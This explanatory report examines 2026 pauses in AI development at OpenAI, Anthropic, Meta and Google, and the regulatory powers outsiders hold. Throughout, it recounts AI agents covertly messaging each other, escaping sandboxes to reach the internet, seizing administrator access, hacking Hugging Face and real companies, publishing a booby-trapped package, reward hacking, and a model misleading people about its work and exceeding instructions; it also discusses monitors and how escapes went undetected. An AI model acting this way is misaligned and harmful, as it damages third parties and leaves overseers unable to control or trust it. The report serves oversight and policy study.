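OpenAI had several chances to stop the work that led to the Hugging Face incident. In May 2026, agents in its training runs began leaving each other messages, although OpenAI meant them to work separately. By 26 May, some had also reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both problems around that time, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, but the training continued.

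That training produced Internal Model 1, OpenAI's name for an unreleased research model that later drove most of the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a retrospective review of the records found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a run that contributed to the model. Training had also rewarded some of the cheating. A stop in late May might therefore have prevented the model from learning these habits, as well as preventing the attack.

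The next chance to stop came on 27 June, when a security tool flagged unusual activity in the research network. Responders traced it to agents taking a hacking test and found that the agents were exchanging messages through an internal service. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. This is the only decision in the episode about whether to stop that we can attribute to a particular group. The on-call staff were not executives, and they may have thought that odd network traffic was normal for a hacking test.

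On 4 July the agents overloaded the service and it failed. Responders then discovered that the agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline, removed the stolen access and fixed the vulnerabilities they had found. OpenAI restarted the cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were on the internet again.

The July stop was too narrow. Responders treated the problem as a faulty service and repaired it, but they didn't deal with agents that would look for another way out. The leaders of the response did not know how much the agents had been communicating, although colleagues had seen signs of it six weeks earlier. In its technical report, OpenAI acknowledged that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

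Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's first public account, Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack itself. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI didn't notice suspicious activity in its own network until 19 July. It began stopping the tests that day and connected them to Hugging Face the next day. The stop came about a week too late to protect Hugging Face, but it was still useful because agents had just gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

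### The pauses of July and August

OpenAI's first broad measure was to pause its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one. A job that only needed a model to run short programs could probably resume early, while one that needed to browse the web might have to wait for a redesign. OpenAI also quarantined the weights of Internal Model 1. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had deactivated the model by September.

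The two-week pause in RL is harder to date. OpenAI announced it on 18 August and did not answer questions about when it had begun, according to The Standard's *OpenAI slows AI model development after agent hacks Hugging Face during testing*. The announcement described the pause in the past tense. If it was over by then, it must have begun by 4 August, at least two days before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra's hacking ability on the night of 6 August. In that case, the conclusion can't have triggered the pause, although early test results might have contributed.

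OpenAI's explanations differ. In August, it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune. In September, it cited the RL pause, which it said came after the Hugging Face incident, as an example of acting on its commitment to slow down or stop. Fortune (2026) also linked the pause to the incident, and it linked the further restrictions to Astra. Altman gave a broader reason in an interview with the journalist Alex Heath, quoted by thezvi, saying that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

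These explanations are compatible if the incident prompted OpenAI to examine its other models more closely and it found problems there too. But they would justify different stops. If the trouble came from one model and one leaky test environment, OpenAI could resume once it had repaired the environment and quarantined the model. If several models were misaligned, better isolation would only contain the problem, and OpenAI would also need to change how it trained them. OpenAI did some of both, applying its alignment methods at more stages of RL and requiring stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training.

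The largest planned RL run, meant for future versions of Astra, stayed on hold for longer because OpenAI wanted to learn from smaller runs first. OpenAI went ahead with it on 28 August because, it wrote, the new safety and security requirements were in place. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. OpenAI hasn't given the large run's original start date, so it's unclear how long the hold delayed it. The company called the run "planned" in August and "restarted" in September, so we don't know whether it had begun before the hold.

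### What the new monitoring costs

The August changes also meant that later research needed more computing power. At the 20% overhead mentioned earlier, monitored models running on 1,000 chips would need roughly 200 more chips for their monitors. The overhead applies only to the computing power used to run monitored models, so if those models used 30% of OpenAI's chips, monitoring would use another 6%.

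For comparison, experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI paid that once, but it has to pay for monitoring as long as the monitored work continues. It may recover some of that money because good monitors would let staff pause one job and leave the rest running. In June and July, staff could not easily see which agents were misbehaving, so a thorough response meant pausing a whole class of work.

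OpenAI said the cost of its delays was great but has not published it. Altman said the company had also moved a lot of computing power to alignment research and the new monitoring systems. We can't tell how much of that computing power came from capability work.

### The restrictions on Astra

The restrictions of 7 August may have been the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). A significant number of Astra jobs were still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI later said that the model also had to pass an alignment test before employees could use it.

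OpenAI has stressed that Astra did not take part in the attack on Hugging Face. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that another internal model from the same family gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's systems in July, using material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI therefore had some evidence about the family's behaviour as well as its test scores, though it presents the incident and the Astra finding as separate developments.

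By 1 September, further tests had convinced OpenAI that Astra was Critical, but it also thought its safeguards were now good enough for a release. In tests designed to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the very hard tasks it was given. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

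The second result is more relevant to whether training could safely resume, because it concerns what the model does when nobody asks it to cause harm. But OpenAI designed the simulation after the attack to look for that kind of behaviour, so it could miss other kinds, as Anthropic's audits did.

The release began on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. OpenAI gave the model to a limited set of organisations first, planned to give paying ChatGPT customers access within days, and reserved the most powerful hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

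### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, an agent in training got past the network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot while trying to identify the author of a blog post. As described earlier, a person was reviewing the alert within 20 minutes. But the training run continued for about two and a half hours before anyone stopped it, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. That is much longer than the 30-minute limit in the August rule.

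The rule might not have applied, because it covers only the most serious alerts. OpenAI found that its monitors had underrated the severity of some similar cases. In others, an agent's failure to get the information it was looking for was taken as a sign that it had not reached the internet. Whether or not the rule applied, most of the delay came after a person had begun to look at the alert, so faster detection would not have helped much. OpenAI revised its procedures for stopping a run.

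The company then paused training, evaluation and other tool use for its most capable models, as Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* described. In a 23 October statement, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI wrote that it had resumed RL and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began. That puts the start on 20 September. Singh's Reuters report, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, dates the incident to 2 September, but this is probably a misprint, since it would make the pause 29 days long.

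During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. They succeeded in several ways, and some reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the faults they exposed, tightened its network restrictions, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and barred internet access during frontier training. It also reported finding no easy way for agents to reach the internet while evading its monitors. The model involved in the September incident will not go back into training.

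This is better evidence for a restart than a promise to be more careful, because OpenAI attacked its own defences and found real weaknesses. But no outsider is known to have checked the repairs. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year, which had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI told the reviewers it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

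### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, while that pause was still in force, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an upgrade to the model it had launched at the start of the month. The new model wrote better and was less likely to leave a complex task unfinished. But it was more likely to mislead people about what it had done, and it sometimes went beyond its instructions without asking or used outside tools when that could be unsafe.

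Explaining the decision to the Wall Street Journal, Jain described a trade-off and said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Suppose a user asks an agent to update a company's website, but the agent doesn't have the password. A persistent agent might look for another way in instead of giving up, which would be helpful if it asked the user for access but dangerous if it used a password it had found elsewhere. Training a model to persist can therefore make it both more useful and less safe.

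Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reported that OpenAI regards this cancellation as separate from the training pause. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reported that the company plans to find out what went wrong and keep using the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, so it gave up a product but kept most of the work behind it. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, from about the start of December, lists safety incidents but includes no later stop at OpenAI.

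### Did OpenAI's rules work?

The restrictions on Astra are the best evidence that the Preparedness Framework can slow a model down. OpenAI imposed them the day after deciding that it could not rule out the Critical level, and more than three weeks before announcing that Astra had reached that level. Without a written threshold, safety staff would have had to persuade executives that better hacking scores were a reason to delay the company's next flagship model.

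The framework had less influence on when work resumed. OpenAI never halted all development of Astra. It let some training and tests continue in environments that met the new requirements, and it restarted the large run for future versions four days before it publicly called Astra Critical. OpenAI had written those requirements during the stop and judged for itself that it had met them. The framework allows this, and it may well have been reasonable, but it means the rules did not set a point at which work could safely restart.

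The framework had little to do with the other stops. OpenAI stopped the long-horizon model, the September run and GPT-6.1 Astra because of how they behaved, which the capability thresholds don't cover. The 30-minute rule does cover behaviour, but it did not lead to a quick stop in the September incident. OpenAI seems to have recognised the problem, since it promised in August to extend the framework to cover its new safeguards in training.

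### Did incidents force the stops?

Most of the 2026 stops followed an incident, and the broadest ones came after a model had reached systems outside the company. This supports the view that OpenAI stops when events leave it little choice. OpenAI had promised for years to slow down if capabilities advanced faster than safety, yet Fortune described the August pause as the first time the company had paused aspects of AI development over safety concerns. The earlier pause in access to the long-horizon model was a smaller exception.

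But OpenAI did not always stop after an incident. In late May, staff saw agents communicating and reaching the internet, and training continued. In late June, responders saw agents misusing an internal service and let the test continue. In September, OpenAI paused nearly all tool use by its most capable models after one agent contacted a public chatbot, even though this did far less damage than the agents had done in June. OpenAI had become much more willing to stop, probably because it now knew what small signs could lead to, and because politicians and the press were watching.

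GPT-6.1 Astra fits this explanation less well, because OpenAI found the faults in its own tests, before customers had the model. Recent incidents may still have influenced the decision, because OpenAI had just apologised for agents that overstepped their limits and would have had trouble defending the release of another.

The incidents also had a common element, persistence, that the stops did not remove. The long-horizon model tried to escape because it wouldn't give up on its task. In the hacking test behind the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. GPT-6.1 Astra, too, was better at finishing tasks and worse at staying within its limits. OpenAI is still investigating the cause in that case, which may be different. If it is the same, the summer's pauses gave OpenAI time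 to improve isolation and monitoring but did not fix the training problem that made them necessary.

### How much was left to OpenAI's leaders?

OpenAI's leaders seem to have had wide discretion over the scope and length of each stop. No published rule required them to pause RL only on models meant for deployment, to pause it for two weeks, or to hold one large run until 28 August. Altman's explanation also sounds like a management judgement. He told Heath, "I think it is a good time to slow down," and did not say that a rule required it.

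OpenAI may have had motives for the pause besides safety. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and another attack could have been very costly. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Competition was a reason not to pause. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, saw the pause as a good sign and argued that pacing means giving a company enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, however long that takes. By that standard, two weeks was long enough only if OpenAI finished the necessary work in that time, and it hasn't published enough for outsiders to judge.

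OpenAI used its discretion in favour of safety when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. The framework did not clearly forbid the release, and the company gave up a more capable product shortly before its annual developer conference. But the same discretion allowed staff to continue the test in June and resume testing on 7 July.

The evidence fits a mixture of these explanations. The Hugging Face incident made OpenAI much more willing to stop, the framework gave it a specific reason to restrict Astra, and its leaders decided most of the details. The safety teams' contribution is harder to establish. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a credible account of who can stop a system needs a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a stop that the company has used or tested. OpenAI has now used several stops and dated some of them, but outsiders don't know who proposed each one, who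 objected, or whether the SAG made a recommendation. For example, the public announcement would have been the same if the SAG had asked for a six-week pause in August and Altman had agreed to two weeks.

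## What have Anthropic and other developers stopped?

Most of OpenAI's stops in 2026 followed an incident. Several of Anthropic's resulted from its own checks on training and security, and the public learned of some of these stops only months later. Much less is known about stops at other developers.

### Holds before 2026

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it from the public for about a year. In a March 2023 essay on its core views about AI safety, it explained that it had chosen to use the model for safety research first. It began offering Claude to customers once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in the meantime, so Anthropic lost the chance to be first. By waiting, Anthropic avoided starting the rush to build chatbots but didn't prevent it. Amodei (2026) still describes the same tension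 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: a leading company can influence others to adopt safer practices, but its lead also speeds up the whole field.

Anthropic held back Claude 3.7 Sonnet for a much shorter time in February 2025, after members of its safety team warned Amodei shortly before launch that the model might help someone make biological weapons. Competitors were hurrying to release their own models, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed for rigorous tests, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays a Bloomberg report. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

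We rarely know this much about a stop, including who raised the concern and who made the decision. But this decision was fairly easy, because a week of tests could settle the question. The same model tended to reward hack, which Anthropic noticed only late in training. The company then began building the monitoring tools it relied on in 2026.

Some delays have little to do with safety. In 2024 The Decoder reported that Anthropic had put off Claude Opus 3.5 without giving a new date. Amodei talked about technical problems, saying that the hardest parts of the work are usually software development and making models run faster, and that a model's personality can change unpredictably between versions. An outsider counting late launches would have treated Opus 3.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same way.

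### Anthropic's stops of 2026

| When | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Reward hacking by Mythos Preview | Three days of RL, discarded | The run, from an earlier checkpoint | Changes to the environments |
| February to June | Mythos' hacking ability | General release | Partners' access and internal use | Release of a model with stronger safeguards |
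| April, about a month | Faulty RL environments | Changes to environments | Unclear how much training went on | Repairs and new certificates |
| Early April to early summer | Security falling behind | Most new product features and some research | Existing products | Team by team, under exit criteria |
| From 23 July | Claude had attacked real systems | Cybersecurity evaluations | Other tests | New controls, by 31 August |
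| Several weeks, ending by 31 August | The same incidents | Higher-risk RL environments | Other RL | Most resumed; some stayed on hold |
| Autumn | Weak filters against misuse | General release of new frontier models | Sale of existing models | Still in force on 30 November |
| Autumn | Unfinished tests and monitoring | Full internal deployment of one model | Limited internal use | Unclear |
| November to January | A higher standard for security and alignment | Pretraining of the next model | Sale of existing models | Due to end in January, if Anthropic is satisfied |

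Anthropic has not said who made these decisions. Its scaling policy gives the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) the final say on relevant development and releases. Discarding three days of training may not have needed approval from either of them. The security team directed the April effort to strengthen the company's defences.

### Mythos Preview

In February, staff noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that had no reviewer. Some training tasks mentioned one, and the model had carried the habit over to the rest. It had also learned to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. If a grader gives credit for admitting uncertainty, a model can earn it by adding caveats to every answer, even those it has good reason to be sure of.

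Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits and changed the environments that had produced them. A pause alone would have left the habits in the model's weights. The rollback also made commercial sense, because few customers want a model that hedges every answer. It is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if safety and commercial interests conflicted.

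The slow release of Mythos is better evidence on that question. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. In June, ordinary customers got Claude Fable 5, which has filters meant to block help with hacking. Anthropic kept Mythos 5, which runs without those filters, for partners. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a highly critical Tech Trenches newsletter post, Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

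Amodei estimated the size of the lost lead himself, while defending the company's record. But Anthropic must have lost revenue by keeping its best model off general sale for four months. The hold had less effect inside the company, where staff used models to look for weaknesses in Anthropic's sandboxes and ran a growing number of autonomous agents.

### April's freeze and staff transfers

Training may have continued during the April freeze on changes to RL environments, since a model can keep learning from unchanged environments. Anthropic took the faulty environments out of use until their owners had fixed them. It had also traced the accidental training on models' written reasoning to several misconfigurations, and found other problems in code that had become messy over time.

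Anthropic's security team started its company-wide effort in the same month. The team thought the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, for three reasons. Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, employees were running more agents than the old controls could handle, and new infrastructure was appearing faster than a security team of fixed size could secure it.

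The roughly 150 product engineers and the researchers who joined this work left other projects to do so. Product teams also paused most new features for customers. By early summer, most teams had met the criteria for returning to their previous work.

Exit criteria are a better way to end a stop than a fixed date, because a team that is behind can't return to its usual work just because the month is over. But Anthropic hasn't published its criteria, so outsiders can't tell how demanding they were. It reports practical results. For example, fewer people and programs have standing access to model weights or customer data, and internal services must verify each other's identity before they communicate.

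Anthropic later admitted that this work had left out evaluations, especially those run with outside partners. At least one Claude model attacked a real organisation during such an evaluation in April, while much of the company was strengthening its own systems.

### The pauses after the July incidents

On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had hacked Hugging Face. This prompted Anthropic to begin searching its own test records on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all cybersecurity evaluations that day and had identified three attacks by the next day, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

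All three incidents happened in exercises run with Irregular, a company that tests AI models. Claude had to break into fictional computer systems to find a hidden piece of information. According to its instructions, it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

- Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. It broke into the company's systems, took passwords and other credentials, and reached several hundred rows of data. In all four runs, it recognised that the target was real and carried on.
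- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on a public registry, where it remained for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, including one at a security company, whose credentials the model then used to get further in.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Later in the run, it realised that the target was real and stopped without being told to.

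Anthropic ordered a stop less than a day after it started looking, but it had not looked closely enough in the preceding months. The first two victims it managed to contact had not noticed anything either. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that in October, Anthropic's share prospectus described four test sessions in which models reached real systems, each lasting 10 to 34 hours. A monitor that raised an alarm within the first hour could have prevented much of the damage.

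Anthropic resumed its internal evaluations after a brief pause. By then it had built a classifier that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person, and had moved high-risk tests to stronger isolation. Outside partners had to wait longer, until they committed to a set of rules. They must now check before every evaluation that the sandbox has no unintended internet access, and must tell the model which targets are off limits. They should also confirm that a task can be solved, because an agent facing an impossible task often looks for a way around it.

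The pause in higher-risk RL lasted several weeks and affected models that Anthropic had not yet released. If training penalises a model whenever a monitor detects an escape, the model may learn to escape undetected. Anthropic modified its classifier to avoid creating this incentive. By 31 August most RL had resumed, though some environments were still on hold.

Pausing the cybersecurity evaluations also had a drawback for safety. These tests show how dangerous an unreleased model could be, and Anthropic uses the results to design its safeguards. A company that stops testing but keeps its launch schedule may release a model it understands less well.

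### Did Anthropic say that it did not need to pause?

Earlier in August, Anthropic argued that it had no immediate reason to pause over its models' growing abilities as long as it followed its safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. By the end of the month, Anthropic described pauses in both testing and training.

The two positions are compatible because Anthropic's argument about what its models could do assumed that its protections worked, and in the July incidents they failed. The company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, which was flawed. Anthropic told Axios that it paused some environments to gain time for real-time monitoring and stronger sandboxes.

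But the claim that a model is safe as long as its safeguards hold is only useful if the company knows whether they are holding. Anthropic's test safeguards had been failing for months before it found out, and it might have taken longer if OpenAI had not disclosed its own incident.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, called the two companies' summer pauses a good first step. But he told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" and that companies still seemed to lack serious preventative controls.

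### The delay of the next pretraining run

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to slow the improvement of AI models so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company had decided to require better alignment and better security for the model's weights than it had at the time. He wrote that the delay was not a response to any safety or security incident, or to any credible concern that one had occurred.

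Some independent evidence supports that. The prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October disclosed a delay of more than a month in pretraining a new frontier model, almost certainly the same delay it later announced. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported rumours from the weekend before the announcement that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption, but a discovery in late November can't have caused a delay disclosed in October. The summer's incidents probably made Anthropic more cautious in general, even if no particular one led to this decision.

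The prospectus cited only the need to protect the weights and other intellectual property from theft, while Amodei's essay also cited alignment. Protecting the weights benefits everyone, since a thief could use a stolen model for attacks, but it also protects some of the company's most valuable property. A developer with no interest in public safety might delay a run just to protect that property. It would have less reason to wait for better alignment, unless misbehaving models were driving customers away.

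Some reports merged this delay with two other decisions in the essay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described a single six-week delay covering both the latest model's release and its use by employees. In the passages Johnson quotes, Amodei treats release and employee use separately. Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. It had also limited employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. The January date applies only to pretraining.

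The pause in releases is hard to date. Tech Trenches reported that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the essay. Scripps News described recent releases of this kind as updates to existing models. So either the pause began after 9 November or it doesn't cover updates.

### How much did the delay stop?

Anthropic kept selling its current models, as Rojas (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. The company did not say how it would use, during the delay, the chips reserved for pretraining. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Archimedes suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one group of models and planned to spend the time on their later training. Recent gains in ability have come increasingly from that later training,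 so Anthropic's models could improve a good deal during the delay.

Amodei called six weeks very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The faster a company is improving its models, the more progress it loses during a delay. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). At that speed, a complete six-week halt would lose about as much progress as a twelve-week halt would have a year before. This halt was far from complete, so Anthropic lost less progress than that.

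Outsiders cannot check the dates because, as Tech Trenches complained, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day pretraining starts. Amodei did not give a day for either the original or the delayed start, though a delay of exactly six weeks would put the original in the last third of November. The prospectus is the best evidence that the schedule really changed, because a company can face legal penalties for false statements to investors. Even Tech Trenches accepts this. Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post thought an employee would blow the whistle if the pause were a sham, which is plausible but weaker evidence.

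Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, so investors do not seem to have considered the delay a serious loss. But index funds had to buy the shares that day, which may explain part of the rise.

No published rule clearly required the delay. The competitor clauses in Anthropic's scaling policy require it to wait in only a few situations, and Amodei did not claim that any of them applied. In the prospectus, Anthropic also seemed unwilling to slow down alone. In thezvi's reading, the company would bring in outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only alongside the rest of the industry. Yet Anthropic disclosed in the same document a delay that it had chosen by itself. The company appears willing to delay by several weeks on its own, but there is no sign that it would delay by a year.

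Anthropic also decides when to restart. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, but it hasn't published a measure of sufficient progress. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi saw no explanation of why Amodei thinks the company would realise this in time. The July incidents partly support that objection, since Anthropic's first account of them relied too much on what Claude had written about its own beliefs.

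### The second round of staff transfers

In the months before the essay, Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from pretraining, RL and inference (running trained models efficiently). By 30 November it was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

Most of the people transferred in April worked on products, and their teams expected to go back once they had met the exit criteria. The autumn transfers instead took people from capability teams, and Nolan reported that the first group of them had moved indefinitely. A hundred people is about 2% of Anthropic's workforce but a larger share of its capability teams, and losing experienced leaders could slow those teams more than the loss of that many people normally would.

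According to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, Amodei said the pretraining delay had helped Anthropic make these moves and had helped it find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. We can't conclude much from that figure without knowing how many of the issues were serious and how many remain. The new systems that Anthropic is setting up to protect model weights may matter more, because the next model is on hold until they are ready.

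### The 14-day wait

Anthropic will also experiment with a 14-day wait after it trains any model that, in Amodei's words, "advances the frontier" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). During those two weeks, nobody may use the new model for research meant to make future models more capable. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself.

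Suppose M finishes training on 1 March. Alignment and security staff can use it for their work immediately. An engineer who wants M to write code for its successor has to wait until 15 March and can use an older model in the meantime. This gives safety staff two weeks to find faults in M before it can pass them on.

Whether a 14-day wait is long enough depends on how often new models arrive. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days apart. If it finished a frontier model every 48 days, a 14-day wait would cover 29% of each interval. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would be longer than the interval, so each model would have a successor before it could help with capability research. Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen its own wait over time.

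The exemption for safety work could also be hard to apply. An engineer who uses M to repair a faulty RL environment makes the next model both safer and more capable. Anthropic counted such work as capability work in its July measurement of safety research, and the same rule would keep the exemption narrow. If staff could instead label it safety research, much of the work on M's successor might continue during the wait. Anthropic decides which work is exempt, which is one of Tech Trenches' main objections.

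### Meta, Google, xAI and Chinese developers

Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed the launch of a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. He also implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. In August, Meta had disclosed that a Muse model hacked another company during a test conducted by Irregular, which had also worked with Anthropic, after another misconfiguration gave the model internet access. The incident may have contributed to the delay. The delay applied only to the launch and may not have slowed Meta's training or internal use of the model.

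Google's Gemini hacked into three companies during a cybersecurity test in May 2026, guessing a password in one case and finding credentials in a public repository in the other two. KTVU reports that Google disclosed this on 18 September, after questions from the Wall Street Journal. Google is not publicly known to have paused any tests or training in response. It could have done so in May without announcing it, since the attacks stayed secret for four months.

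Even Anthropic, which publishes more than most developers, reported its February rollback only at the end of August. If it had published nothing, nobody outside the company would have known about the rollback or the April freeze. The number of known stops at a company is a poor measure of its caution because it depends heavily on how much the company chooses to reveal.

No safety stop is publicly known at xAI, Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek either. The three Chinese companies had not published safety frameworks when the Future of Life Institute graded them, so outsiders would have no written threshold to help them tell whether a late model launch was due to a safety decision or a technical problem.

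## Who outside a company can stop its work?

As of December 2026, no regulator has clear power to halt a training run at OpenAI or Anthropic. Outsiders can study a company's evidence, publish criticism or seek a fine, and the European Commission can keep a model off the European market. Rosenbacke and colleagues concluded in October that, at most developers, outsiders can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything.

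| Power | Who has it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| See evidence | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that reviews part of Anthropic's Risk Reports; California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports | SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish; the Office has no clear power to order changes |
| Publish findings | METR, at Anthropic | Anthropic can redact details |
| Require a change | The European Commission; California's attorney general, indirectly, by seeking fines | The Commission's powers depend on the European market; California's mostly depend on what a company has promised |
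| Forbid | The European Commission | Covers sale in the EU, not training elsewhere |

### Does the EU's power reach training?

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. The Commission has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 basic arithmetic operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models' weights.

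If the Commission suspects a problem, it can demand documents under Article 91 of the Act. Under Article 92, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If the tests raise a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, Article 93 lets it ask the developer to reduce that risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict sales of the model, or to withdraw or recall it. A company that refuses such a request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

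These powers mostly don't cover training. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. If a company in San Francisco used M, the imaginary model from earlier sections, only to write code for M's successor, M might never enter the European market, and the Commission would have little power over it. The developer of a very large model must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the computing threshold, or of learning that it will, but it doesn't need permission to continue.

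The Commission can still influence training indirectly, because a developer that expects to lose European customers over M has a reason to fix M early or not build it. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, also covers earlier stages. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Each company makes that judgement itself, at least at first. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, and OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly in response to the code.

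### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, regulates how a large developer explains its decisions and leaves the decisions to the company. The developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things:

- how it reviews test results and protections when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
- how it uses outside assessors;
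- how it makes sure that staff follow the framework.

Under California's SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

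The law doesn't require a company to get the state's approval before it trains or releases anything. A company could comply by writing that its chief executive decides alone, publishing the test results and releasing the model. If it broke its own framework, the attorney general could seek a fine, and the law's whistleblower protections make it more likely that the state would find out.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates similar duties, gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, and sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the act close to California's law. The ban would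 have covered only release, so a company could still have trained the model and used it internally.

### The White House accord

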